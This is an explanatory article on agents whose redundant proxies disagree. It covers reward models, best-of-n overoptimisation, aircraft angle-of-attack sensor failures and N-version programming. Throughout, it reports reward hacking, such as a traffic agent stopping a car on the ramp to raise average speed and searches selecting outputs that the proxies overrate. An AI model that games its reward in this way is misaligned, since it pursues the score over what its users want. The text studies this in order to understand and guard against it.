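# How an agent should act when redundant proxies for the same goal disagree

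## Proxies for a goal, and how they come to disagree

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a program that writes software, or a controller that sets the dose on an insulin pump. The people who build or use an agent can seldom directly measure what they want from it, so they give it something they can measure. What they want is the true goal, and the signal they measure in its place is a proxy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of recommender systems, whose engineers want users to be well but cannot measure well-being, so they use click-through rates or watch time.

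A goal often has several proxies. Someone baking bread wants a loaf that has cooked through, but she cannot see inside it, so she relies on the timer, the colour of the crust, and the hollow sound of the loaf when she taps it. These proxies are redundant because they are all meant to track the same thing. In her own kitchen, with her usual recipe, they have always agreed, so she has never needed to know which to trust if they disagreed. Artificial agents can also have redundant proxies that conflict, such as two sensors on one robot, or a suite of software tests and a written specification.

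Many proxies are learned. A reward model is a model that developers train on human judgements so that it can score another system's outputs. In the usual procedure, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set out, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The model then learns a score r for each response such that

P(response 2 beats response 1) = σ(r₂ − r₁),

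where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large gap gives near certainty. Only the gap matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Away from the comparisons that people actually made, a score is an extrapolation, "learned rather than observed" in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Developers sometimes train several reward models for the same task and use them together as an ensemble, which gives them redundant proxies by design.

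Proxies disagree when their scores or rankings of the same action differ by more than their usual noise. This tends to happen under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it met in training.

### What agreement in training leaves open

A long record of agreement between proxies is no reason to trust one of them over another. Suppose two reward models give the same score gap on every pair of responses in the training data. By the formula above, each recorded judgement is then equally probable under both models, so the data give no evidence for one over the other. If the models only rank every pair the same way, their accuracy is still identical. More data of the same kind would not help, because only a case on which the models differ can separate them, and the training set has no such case.

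Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong results on held-out data from the training domain. These predictors can still behave very differently in use. The paper documents the problem in medical imaging, language processing, genomics and other fields.

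Reward models are a clean example. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, pairing each of five seeds for pretraining, the general first stage, with each of five for fine-tuning on human judgements. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds chose differently more than half the time. That figure alone may overstate the problem, since two of the 16 summaries can be nearly equal in merit. However, models with other pretraining seeds also scored the winners markedly lower than the model that had picked them, which is harder to explain by near ties.

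Even feedback that is never wrong can leave the goal ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer whose training labels are all correct. Those labels fit two goals equally well, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give", which differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to catch. Formally, a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same best policies under every training distribution. A training method that does not favour any of the equally capable agents may then produce one that pursues the wrong objective. The paper proves that this can happen but does not estimate how often. Real learning algorithms do favour some solutions, though nobody has shown that they favour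 the intended one.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat reward functions that would have led to similar behaviour in training as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down.

### Three causes of a split

**A proxy breaks.** The baker's timer sticks. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, until the station's wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind". The jam doesn't change the weather or the links between wind, rain and temperature, so an agent that learns of the fault can rely on what it knows about wind in general and what the other measurements imply. In the example, somebody tells the agent about the jam. Otherwise it would have only a wind reading that fits badly with the other measurements.

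**A new situation separates things that used to go together.** The baker tries a sweeter dough, which browns early. She sees the color correctly, but a brown crust no longer means the bread is cooked through. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a cow detector whose developers trained and tested it on cows in grassy fields. The detector may have come to rely on the grass, in which case it misses a cow standing on sand. Other examples are the CoinRun game, in which the coin lay at the far right of every training level, and a gridworld whose two terrain sensors stop agreeing at test time. No instrument is broken in these cases. The proxies always measured different things, but the difference didn't show in the earlier situations.

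**The agent's own search finds the rare actions on which the proxies differ.** The baker's oven, flour and recipe are unchanged, but she looks for a quicker way to brown the crust and finds the grill, which leaves the middle raw. Overoptimisation is the general term for pushing a proxy so hard that its score rises while progress towards the true goal stalls or reverses. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gains score by exploiting a flaw in the proxy.

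A proxy that correlates well with the true goal can still be unsafe to optimize. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in simulators of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control and in the Atari game Riverraid. The true reward dropped with five of them. They then measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, once early in training and once when the proxy score was at its highest. The correlation was lower at the later point but still high, and in most cases reward hacking occurred even though the correlation was positive. However, the most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking, and the one negatively correlated pair showed the most.

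That negative pair was a traffic task in which average speed stood in for commute time. Small policy networks let their car merge from an on-ramp onto the highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the car on the ramp never reached its destination. In the same kind of simulation, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a clear positive correlation between speed and short commutes. They measured it over a model of ordinary human driving, and human drivers rarely stay parked on a ramp. A correlation that holds over one range of behaviour may not hold outside it, and optimisation can take an agent outside that range.

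Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a proxy needs only to correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy visits. The two may diverge without limit on actions that the base policy rarely or never takes. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that an agent may exploit such actions when it optimises hard. In the traffic simulation, an agent that optimised speed without restraint ended with a true reward of about −57,000, compared with −2,300 for the human-like base policy.

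A small example from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows the mechanism in numbers. A system can produce five outputs:

| Output | Share of ordinary outputs | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Outputs a, b and c make up 96 per cent of the system's ordinary outputs. The proxy ranks these three correctly and is never off by more than 0.1 on any of them. Its correlation with the true value over all ordinary outputs is about 0.93. A second proxy that happened to score every output at its true value would differ from the first by more than 0.1 on only one ordinary output in 25.

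The system then draws n outputs at random and returns the one that scores highest on the first proxy, a method known as best-of-n. Output e has the highest score of any output, so the system returns e whenever e is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Outputs drawn (n) | System returns e | Proxies disagree about the returned output | Average score on first proxy | Average true value |
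|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 4% | 28% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 98% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A little search more than doubles the true value. With 100 draws, the system does slightly worse than with no search, and the proxies disagree about nearly everything it returns, even though neither the proxies nor the generator has changed. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. They also describe cases in which the true value rises throughout or falls from the start. Wahi notes that a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm in selection, because it still ranks the outputs correctly. The harm depends on whether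 the errors fall on the actions that the search favours.

The pattern appears in simulated robots too. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm sample several candidate movements, score them with a simulator that contained deliberate errors, and choose the one with the highest score. They compared these scores with those from an error-free copy of the simulator. In one test, they allowed only movements that the faulty simulator rated safe. The number of decisions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Sampling more candidates still helped on average. Under the ordinary weighted scoring, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion across all 60 task cases from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent using the error-free simulator.

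The causes can combine, since an agent that searches hard may cause its own distribution shift, but each needs a different fix. A jammed gauge needs replacing. When a new situation makes two proxies disagree, someone has to decide which was closer to what people wanted. If an agent's search has led it to options where the proxies are wrong, it could search less.

### Three responses

An agent that notices its proxies disagree has to choose how to act before anyone fixes them. One option is to keep deciding on its own, but cautiously. It can do this through conservative aggregation, which combines the proxy scores so that disagreement lowers an action's score. A baker does the same by leaving a loaf in the oven until the timer, crust and sound all indicate that it is ready.

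Another option is deferral, in which the agent gives up the decision. It can hand the decision to a supervisor, meaning a person or a stronger system, or take a fallback action that somebody chose in advance, such as stopping. The baker, for example, defers by asking a friend who knows bread and doing what the friend says.

When an agent makes a query, it asks for information but still makes the decision itself. The baker phones the same friend, asks whether sweet dough browns early, and then decides what to do with the loaf herself.

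The literature often uses "asking for help" for both deferral and queries. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies deferral, in which an agent asks for help and an expert supplies its action for that step. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies queries, in which people say which of two behaviours they prefer and their answers are used to estimate the true reward. After a deferral, the outcome depends on how well the supervisor chooses, and the agent need not understand anything. The agent does have to interpret the answer to a query, and it may draw the wrong conclusion even if the supervisor answered perfectly.

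### A running example

Suppose an agent has three proxies for one goal. All three use the same 0-to-10 scale, and their scores never differed by more than a point during training. The agent must now choose between two options.

| | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 9 | 9 | 2 |

We can assume for now that A is worth 6, its score on all three proxies. B's scores have two possible explanations. The third proxy may be broken, like the jammed wind gauge, in which case B is worth 9 and the 2 reflects an individual error, the part of a proxy's error that the other proxies do not share. Or the first two proxies may share an error, and B is worth 2. Both may respond to something that used to accompany the goal and no longer does, or the agent may have found B in a long search precisely because both overrate it. Engineers call shared error common-mode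 error. When it affects every proxy, it leaves them in agreement. This is why, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, disagreement among judges reflects only the part of their error that they do not share.

An agent that picks A loses three points if the third proxy is broken, and an agent that picks B loses four if the other two are wrong. The six scores in the table are the same in both cases.

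## How engineers handle sensors that disagree

Engineers faced this problem long before reward models existed. Aircraft carry duplicate sensors, and when the readings disagree, a flight computer may have only seconds to act. Control engineers call the usual procedure fault detection, isolation and recovery.

Angle-of-attack sensors are a good example because official investigators have documented in detail how flight computers responded when these sensors failed. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle by turning with the airflow. A Boeing 737 MAX has two vanes, and an Airbus A320 or A321 has three.

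### From residual to response

Engineers start by computing a residual, which is a sensor's reading minus its expected reading. The expected reading can come from another sensor, the average of several sensors, or a calculation. If the left vane reads 9 degrees and the right vane reads 4, the left vane's residual relative to the right is 5 degrees.

Two healthy vanes rarely agree exactly, so the computer compares the difference between their readings with a threshold and treats anything larger as a fault. It then tries to identify the faulty sensor. If it succeeds, it excludes that sensor and carries on with the others. If it can't, it degrades the service, for example by switching off the function that relied on the reading.

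Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. Suppose the noise in the residual follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, a fault adds 4 degrees, and the computer checks once a second.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Chance that a single check misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 164 | 2% |
| 3° | 10 | 16% |
| 4° | 0.2 | 50% |
| 5° | 0.002 | 84% |

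No threshold in the table does well on both counts. One solution is to wait for the fault to persist. If the computer raises the alarm only after three checks in a row above 3 degrees, false alarms drop from ten an hour to about one in 14,000 hours, and it still catches the fault in a little over four seconds on average. These figures hold only if the noise in one second is unrelated to the noise in the next, which would not be true during a gust that lasts ten seconds.

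Engineers set thresholds using what they know about the hardware. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees for the redesigned 737 MAX based on the sensor's tolerances and the differences that normal airflow causes between the two sides of the fuselage, according to the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020).

### Voting, middle values and intervals

A system with two sensors can detect a fault by comparing them, but it can't tell which sensor is wrong. If one vane reads 9 degrees and the other reads 4, the difference is 5 degrees whichever one is faulty. A system with two channels, whether they are sensors or programs, therefore needs a safe response when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples that used pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats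 and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay and the crew used backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when the two programs disagreed.

With three sensors, a computer can also locate a single fault. If the readings are 4, 4 and 9, the odd one out is probably wrong, and majority voting discards it. If each sensor works with probability R and they fail independently, at least two of the three work with probability

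3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.9 this gives 0.972. At R = 0.5 voting brings no gain, and below that it makes things worse.

The formula depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If each of three sensors fails independently on one flight in 1,000, two or more will fail on about three flights in a million. If a shared cause such as icing disables two sensors on only one flight in 20,000, that adds 50 flights in a million.

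A controller can also use the middle reading without working out which sensor is faulty. With readings of 4, 5 and 30, the average is 13 but the middle value is 5. If only one of the three sensors is wrong, the middle value stays within the range of the two good readings, however far off the bad one is.

In interval fusion, each sensor reports a range that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie inside at least n − f of the ranges, so the computer keeps only values that meet this condition. Suppose five thermometers report 18–21, 19–22, 20–23, 20–22 and 25–27 degrees. No temperature fits all five ranges, so at least one thermometer is faulty. If the computer allows for one fault, it keeps the temperatures that lie in at least four ranges, which are 20–21. If it allows for two, it needs only three ranges to overlap and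 keeps 20–22, which is safer but less precise.

We can apply these methods to option B from the running example, which scored 9, 9 and 2. The three proxies never differed by more than a point in training, so half a point either way is a reasonable range for each score. Majority voting and the middle value both give 9. Interval fusion gives 8.5 to 9.5 if at most one proxy is wrong. If two may be wrong, a value needs to fit only one range, so B could be worth about 9 or about 2. An agent that uses any of these methods to choose B assumes a limit on how many proxies can fail at once, and the scores don't support that assumption.

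A physical model can act as one more sensor. In still air, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch of the aircraft's nose minus the angle of its flight path. A computer that knows the pitch, speed and rate of climb can therefore estimate the angle of attack without using the vanes that measure it. But the estimate depends on other instruments, which can also fail together. Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, found that blocked drain holes in one aircraft's airspeed probes had corrupted all three of its airspeed systems at various times during take-off and climb. The aircraft's monitoring system detected the errors, though the crew did not.

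### When two vanes freeze alike

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways flight 888T, an Airbus A320, took off from Perpignan in France for checks before the airline returned it to its owner. BEA, the French investigator, reports in *Information Sheet I* that two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack vanes stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and stayed fixed for the rest of the flight. Water had got into them while workers prepared the aircraft for repainting, and it had then frozen. The third vane could still move, but the two frozen ones outnumbered it. The accident summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* notes that the freezing left the stall protection inoperative. The crew, who did not know about the ice according to the Flight Safety Foundation, later tested that protection, lost control and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

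A similar freeze occurred six years later, on 5 November 2014, as Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, climbed out of Bilbao. Vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. According to an interim report by the German investigator, BFU (2015), the flight computers compared each vane with the average of all three and rejected any vane that strayed too far from it. They used only vanes 1 and 2 to control the aircraft unless they had rejected one of them.

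A reading of 4.5 degrees was harmless at first, but the angle at which the stall protection takes over falls as the aircraft speeds up. During the climb, that angle dropped to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet a minute and lost roughly 4,000 feet before the captain levelled it by pulling the stick all the way back.

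About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected vane 3, the only one working. They compared each vane with the average of all three, which made this error more likely. If the two frozen vanes read w and the working vane reads c, the average is (2w + c)/3. The working vane then differs from the average by two-thirds of the gap between w and c, while each frozen vane differs by only one-third, so the correct reading crosses the rejection threshold first.

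People also suspected the wrong vane. A fault message on board named vane 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed its data. The crew tried this, but nothing changed. After looking at the readings, the technicians suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off unit 2, which put the aircraft into a mode with fewer automatic protections. After holding the stick back for almost an hour, they no longer had to, and they landed safely.

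A rough calculation from the BFU's figures suggests how a physical model could have helped. When the captain took over, the nose pointed 3.5 degrees down. At the speeds in the report, a descent of 4,000 feet a minute follows a path about 5 to 6 degrees below the horizontal. In still air, that implies an angle of attack of around 2 degrees, less than half the frozen vanes' reading.

After the incident, Airbus recommended that crews in this situation switch off two of the three data units, which disables the stall protection. The European regulator made the procedure mandatory. Pilots can follow it without knowing which vane is right.

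The original Boeing 737 MAX had a simpler weakness, because its MCAS software acted on one angle-of-attack vane at a time and had no second reading to compare. Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the controls feel too light in some rare manoeuvres. The software pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high. False readings from a single vane triggered it in two crashes, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair had left the replacement vane miscalibrated. The 737 MAX had an alert for disagreeing vanes, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

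The revised MCAS software compares the readings from both vanes and shuts MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can't identify the faulty vane, but this isn't necessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS and seldom enter the conditions for which Boeing built it. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the tail's stabiliser, so that pilots keep control even if it activates by mistake. That limit would still help if both vanes gave the same false reading, which the comparison would miss.

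### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers have tried to avoid shared errors in software by having separate teams write the same program and then combining the versions' outputs by vote. They call this N-version programming. It works best if the versions fail independently, and Knight and Leveson ran an experiment to test whether they do.

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, working from the same specification and under instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed on those inputs, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of them. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs.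 Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. They also noted that their result came from a single application and that it did not show that N-version programming never works.

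Critics, most of them connected with Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, argued that more disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with programs developed by a method close to the critics' own. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably not reduce such faults much.

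Voting still reduced failures from about 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40 for a group of three. But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure counts imply that a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tested 48 programs written by different agents and models in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

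With majority voting among three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. The other 20 faulty programs failed on about 406 inputs each. Groups of three were less likely than single programs to fail at all (32 per cent compared with 44 per cent), but the groups that did fail failed on about 416 inputs each. Voting did not remove mistakes that two members of a group shared.

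Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the loss over a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement in reliability that would be expected if the programs failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30 per cent. They did not test reward models, but ensembles of reward models with similar training may have the same problem.

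### Where learned proxies differ from sensors

An agent can treat proxy scores like sensor readings by computing the gaps between them and excluding a proxy or stopping when a gap exceeds a threshold. If its proxies are sensors, as on a robot, these methods apply directly. Learned proxies differ from sensors in two important ways.

**Engineers can check a sensor against the thing it measures.** Before a 737 MAX could return to service, its operator had to hold each angle-of-attack vane at a known angle in a fixture and compare the reading. This test identifies a bad vane without voting, and it would catch two vanes that were wrong in the same way. AI developers have no known value of "what the user wants" to compare a proxy against. They can ask people to judge an action, but people also miss things, like the engineer in Friedl and colleagues' example who overlooks subtle bugs. It is also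 harder for developers to set a threshold for disagreement. Boeing could work from the vane's tolerances, but the normal gap between two reward models comes from their training data and may not hold under distribution shift.

**An agent that searches for high scores tends to find options that its proxies overrate, as in the best-of-n example.** Flight computers don't search for conditions that fool their sensors, such as those that froze two of the A321's vanes.

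Even if proxies had the independent errors that Knight and Leveson failed to find, a majority vote would not protect an agent that compares enough actions. Suppose each of three proxies badly overrates one action in 1,000, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them overrate a randomly chosen action is about three in a million. If the agent compares 1,000 random actions, the chance that a majority overrates at least one of them is 0.3 per cent. If it compares a million, the chance is 95 per cent, and the agent will pick an overrated action if its inflated score is higher than the scores of the accurately rated actions.

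## What agreement and disagreement among proxies can show

An agent can measure how far its proxies differ from one another. To choose well, it needs to know how far they are from the true goal, which it cannot observe. A simple model of the proxies' errors shows how much the agent can infer about that distance from the proxies' disagreement.

### Splitting the error in two

Suppose an agent has J proxies that score actions on the same scale. The score that proxy j gives an action is

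scoreⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the action's true value, c is the error that all the proxies share, and uⱼ is the individual error of proxy j. Suppose too that these errors are unrelated to one another and average zero over the actions the agent considers. The variance of such an error is the average of its square. Call the variance of each proxy's total error σ², and let ρ be the fraction of it that is shared. The shared error then has variance ρσ², and each individual error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The number ρ is also the correlation between the errors of any two proxies.

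If the agent averages the scores, the shared error survives in full, because every score contains it. The individual errors partly cancel, and their average has only 1/J of the variance of a single one. The error of the average score therefore has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The agent can measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean removes both q and c, which are the same in every score, so only the individual errors remain. The expected disagreement is

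σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

These two quantities add to σ². Averaging removes the part of the error that shows up as disagreement, and the rest stays in the average, where the agent can't detect it. Afrin and Shihab derive both formulas and a version for proxies whose errors differ in size.

We can also ask how many proxies with fully independent errors would give an equally accurate average. This effective number of proxies is

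J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for respondents who resemble one another. With five proxies and ρ = 0.6, it gives an effective number of 5/3.4, or about 1.5. More proxies of the same kind would hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7 here.

The table shows what happens to five proxies as the shared fraction grows, with σ² set to 1.

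| Shared fraction (ρ) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The proxies in the first row disagree the most and have the most accurate average. Those in the last row nearly always agree, and their average is hardly more accurate than a single proxy. Real ensembles also differ in σ², so close agreement could equally mean that every proxy is accurate, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

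If proxies use the same scale but score an action differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Option B in the running example scored 9, 9 and 2. Whatever B is worth, at least one of its proxies must be off by 3.5 points or more, because no value is closer than that to both 9 and 2. This doesn't follow if the proxies use different scales. Reward models have no natural zero, so one of them may add a constant to the scores of all responses to a given prompt. Its scores would then differ from the other models' scores, but its ranking of the responses would stay the same.

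### Option C

Suppose the agent from the running example finds a third option.

| | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Option C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Option C is worth 1, but all three proxies score it 9, so the agent sees no disagreement that could warn it of the error. On the Lufthansa flight, the third vane gave a different reading when the other two froze. For C, the average, the median, the lowest score and the average minus a penalty for disagreement are all 9, so an agent using any of these rules would rate C at least as highly as every other option.

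In a second situation, the scores are the same but the proxies are right, and C is worth 9. A rule that uses only the scores has the same input in both situations, so it must make the same choice, or choose with the same probabilities, whether C is good or bad.

An agent could still reject C because a score of 9 seems too good to be true. If it takes A instead, it gains five points when C is worth 1 and loses three when C is worth 9, so it does better on average only if the chance of the shared error is above three in eight. The agent has to estimate that chance from evidence other than the scores.

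Afrin and Shihab prove in general that no amount of data on scores alone can determine the error that proxies share. Each score is the sum of an action's true value and a proxy's error. Suppose the true values of some actions rise and those of others fall, with the changes averaging to zero, and each action's change is subtracted from every proxy's error on that action. The scores stay the same. The disagreements among proxies also stay the same, because all their errors on an action shift by the same amount. But the shared error changes, so the same scores fit different true values and different shared errors.

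The proof leaves two options: checking some actions against information from outside the ensemble, or making assumptions about the form of the shared error. The second option gives an answer that is only as good as the assumptions. The limit also matters when people use disagreement to choose which cases to ask about, because they will tend to skip cases like C.

### What a longer search can cost

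Suppose an agent picks whichever of K candidates has the highest average score. That candidate scores at least as high as the truly best one, so if it is worth less, its error (score minus true value) must be larger by at least the difference in value. The agent's loss is that difference, so it can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the K candidates.

That gap grows slowly if large errors are no more common than a bell curve would make them. Under this assumption, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected loss is at most

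2√(2v ln K),

where v, for bell-curve errors, is the error variance of the average score. The table gives this limit in units of σ, the standard deviation of a single proxy's error.

| Candidates (K) | One proxy | Five proxies, ρ = 0.6 | Unlimited proxies, ρ = 0.6 | Five independent proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 |

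Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 10,000 doubles the limit. Increasing the number of correlated proxies from five to infinity lowers the limit by only 6 per cent, while making the five independent would nearly halve it.

The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, and actual losses can be much smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, and the average loss never exceeded 12 per cent of the limit. If the agent uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, the limit holds only if its errors on new candidates still meet the formula's conditions, given everything it has learned. An agent that has found a flaw in its proxies and keeps returning to it violates this requirement.

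### How much error reward models share

Eisenstein and colleagues provided some of the best early evidence in 2023. They found that equally accurate reward models often ranked different responses highest, then tested whether ensembles would help. They used two kinds of ensemble, each with five models. The models in one kind were pretrained separately, while those in the other shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning.

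Eisenstein and colleagues used each ensemble of reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the winner with an ordinary output. The larger model scored the winner higher 90 per cent of the time with separate pretraining and 87.3 per cent with shared pretraining. Single reward models averaged 85.3 per cent. The separate pretraining runs differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. Even this small difference helped, because reward models from the same run tended to overrate the same summaries.

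The ensembles did less well when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model towards high scores. An assistant trained for helpfulness began writing about half of its answers as lists. In the human comparisons used to train the reward models, only about 8 per cent of answers were lists, and people preferred and rejected them at similar rates. A model trained to write high-quality summaries doubled their length and copied more from the original post, while one trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All of this happened with both the ensembles of separately pretrained models and their individual members.

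The researchers suggest that ensembles show uncertainty well near the line between better and worse outputs but poorly far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can lead a system to produce outputs on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab later measured the effect on other reward models. An ensemble of four, from three model families, had an effective number of about 1.5. With 32 candidates from one generator, using four reward models instead of one cut the overstatement in the winner's score by a third, from 1.19 to 0.80. The loss relative to the best candidate fell by only a tenth, from 1.80 to 1.62. These figures use another reward model as the measure of quality, so they include that model's mistakes.

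A second audit avoided that problem by using school maths problems with known answers. It used five reward models to choose among 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 problems. Choosing by their plain average score gave a correct solution for 10 per cent of the problems, although more than a third had at least one correct candidate. Single reward models did slightly worse on average. Five other rules, some of which weighted the models differently, scored between 7.5 and 10.8 per cent, and none was clearly better or worse than the plain average. The test could easily have missed a modest improvement, because the small model that wrote the solutions got only 3 per cent of them right.

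### Correlated errors among language models

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, often from several companies in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do on two public leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models. On the smaller one, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time if they picked at random. They chose the same one 60 per cent of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

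Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number to 1.9.

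People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But the judges did no better on a task with definite correct answers, where their effective number was 2.0. Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of human annotators on three sets of sentence questions.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of these. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the panel was wrong on 37 per cent of the items where at least one judge disagreed. An agent could reasonably treat disagreement among these judges as a warning, but it would be a mistake to assume that a unanimous verdict must be correct.

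Two smaller results also suggest that proxies can agree without being correct. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models labelled the kinds of difficulty that students had in maths tutoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to science and maths questions and concluded that agreement signals correctness only under some conditions. In an exploratory check, confident errors recurred across models from different companies more often than chance would explain.

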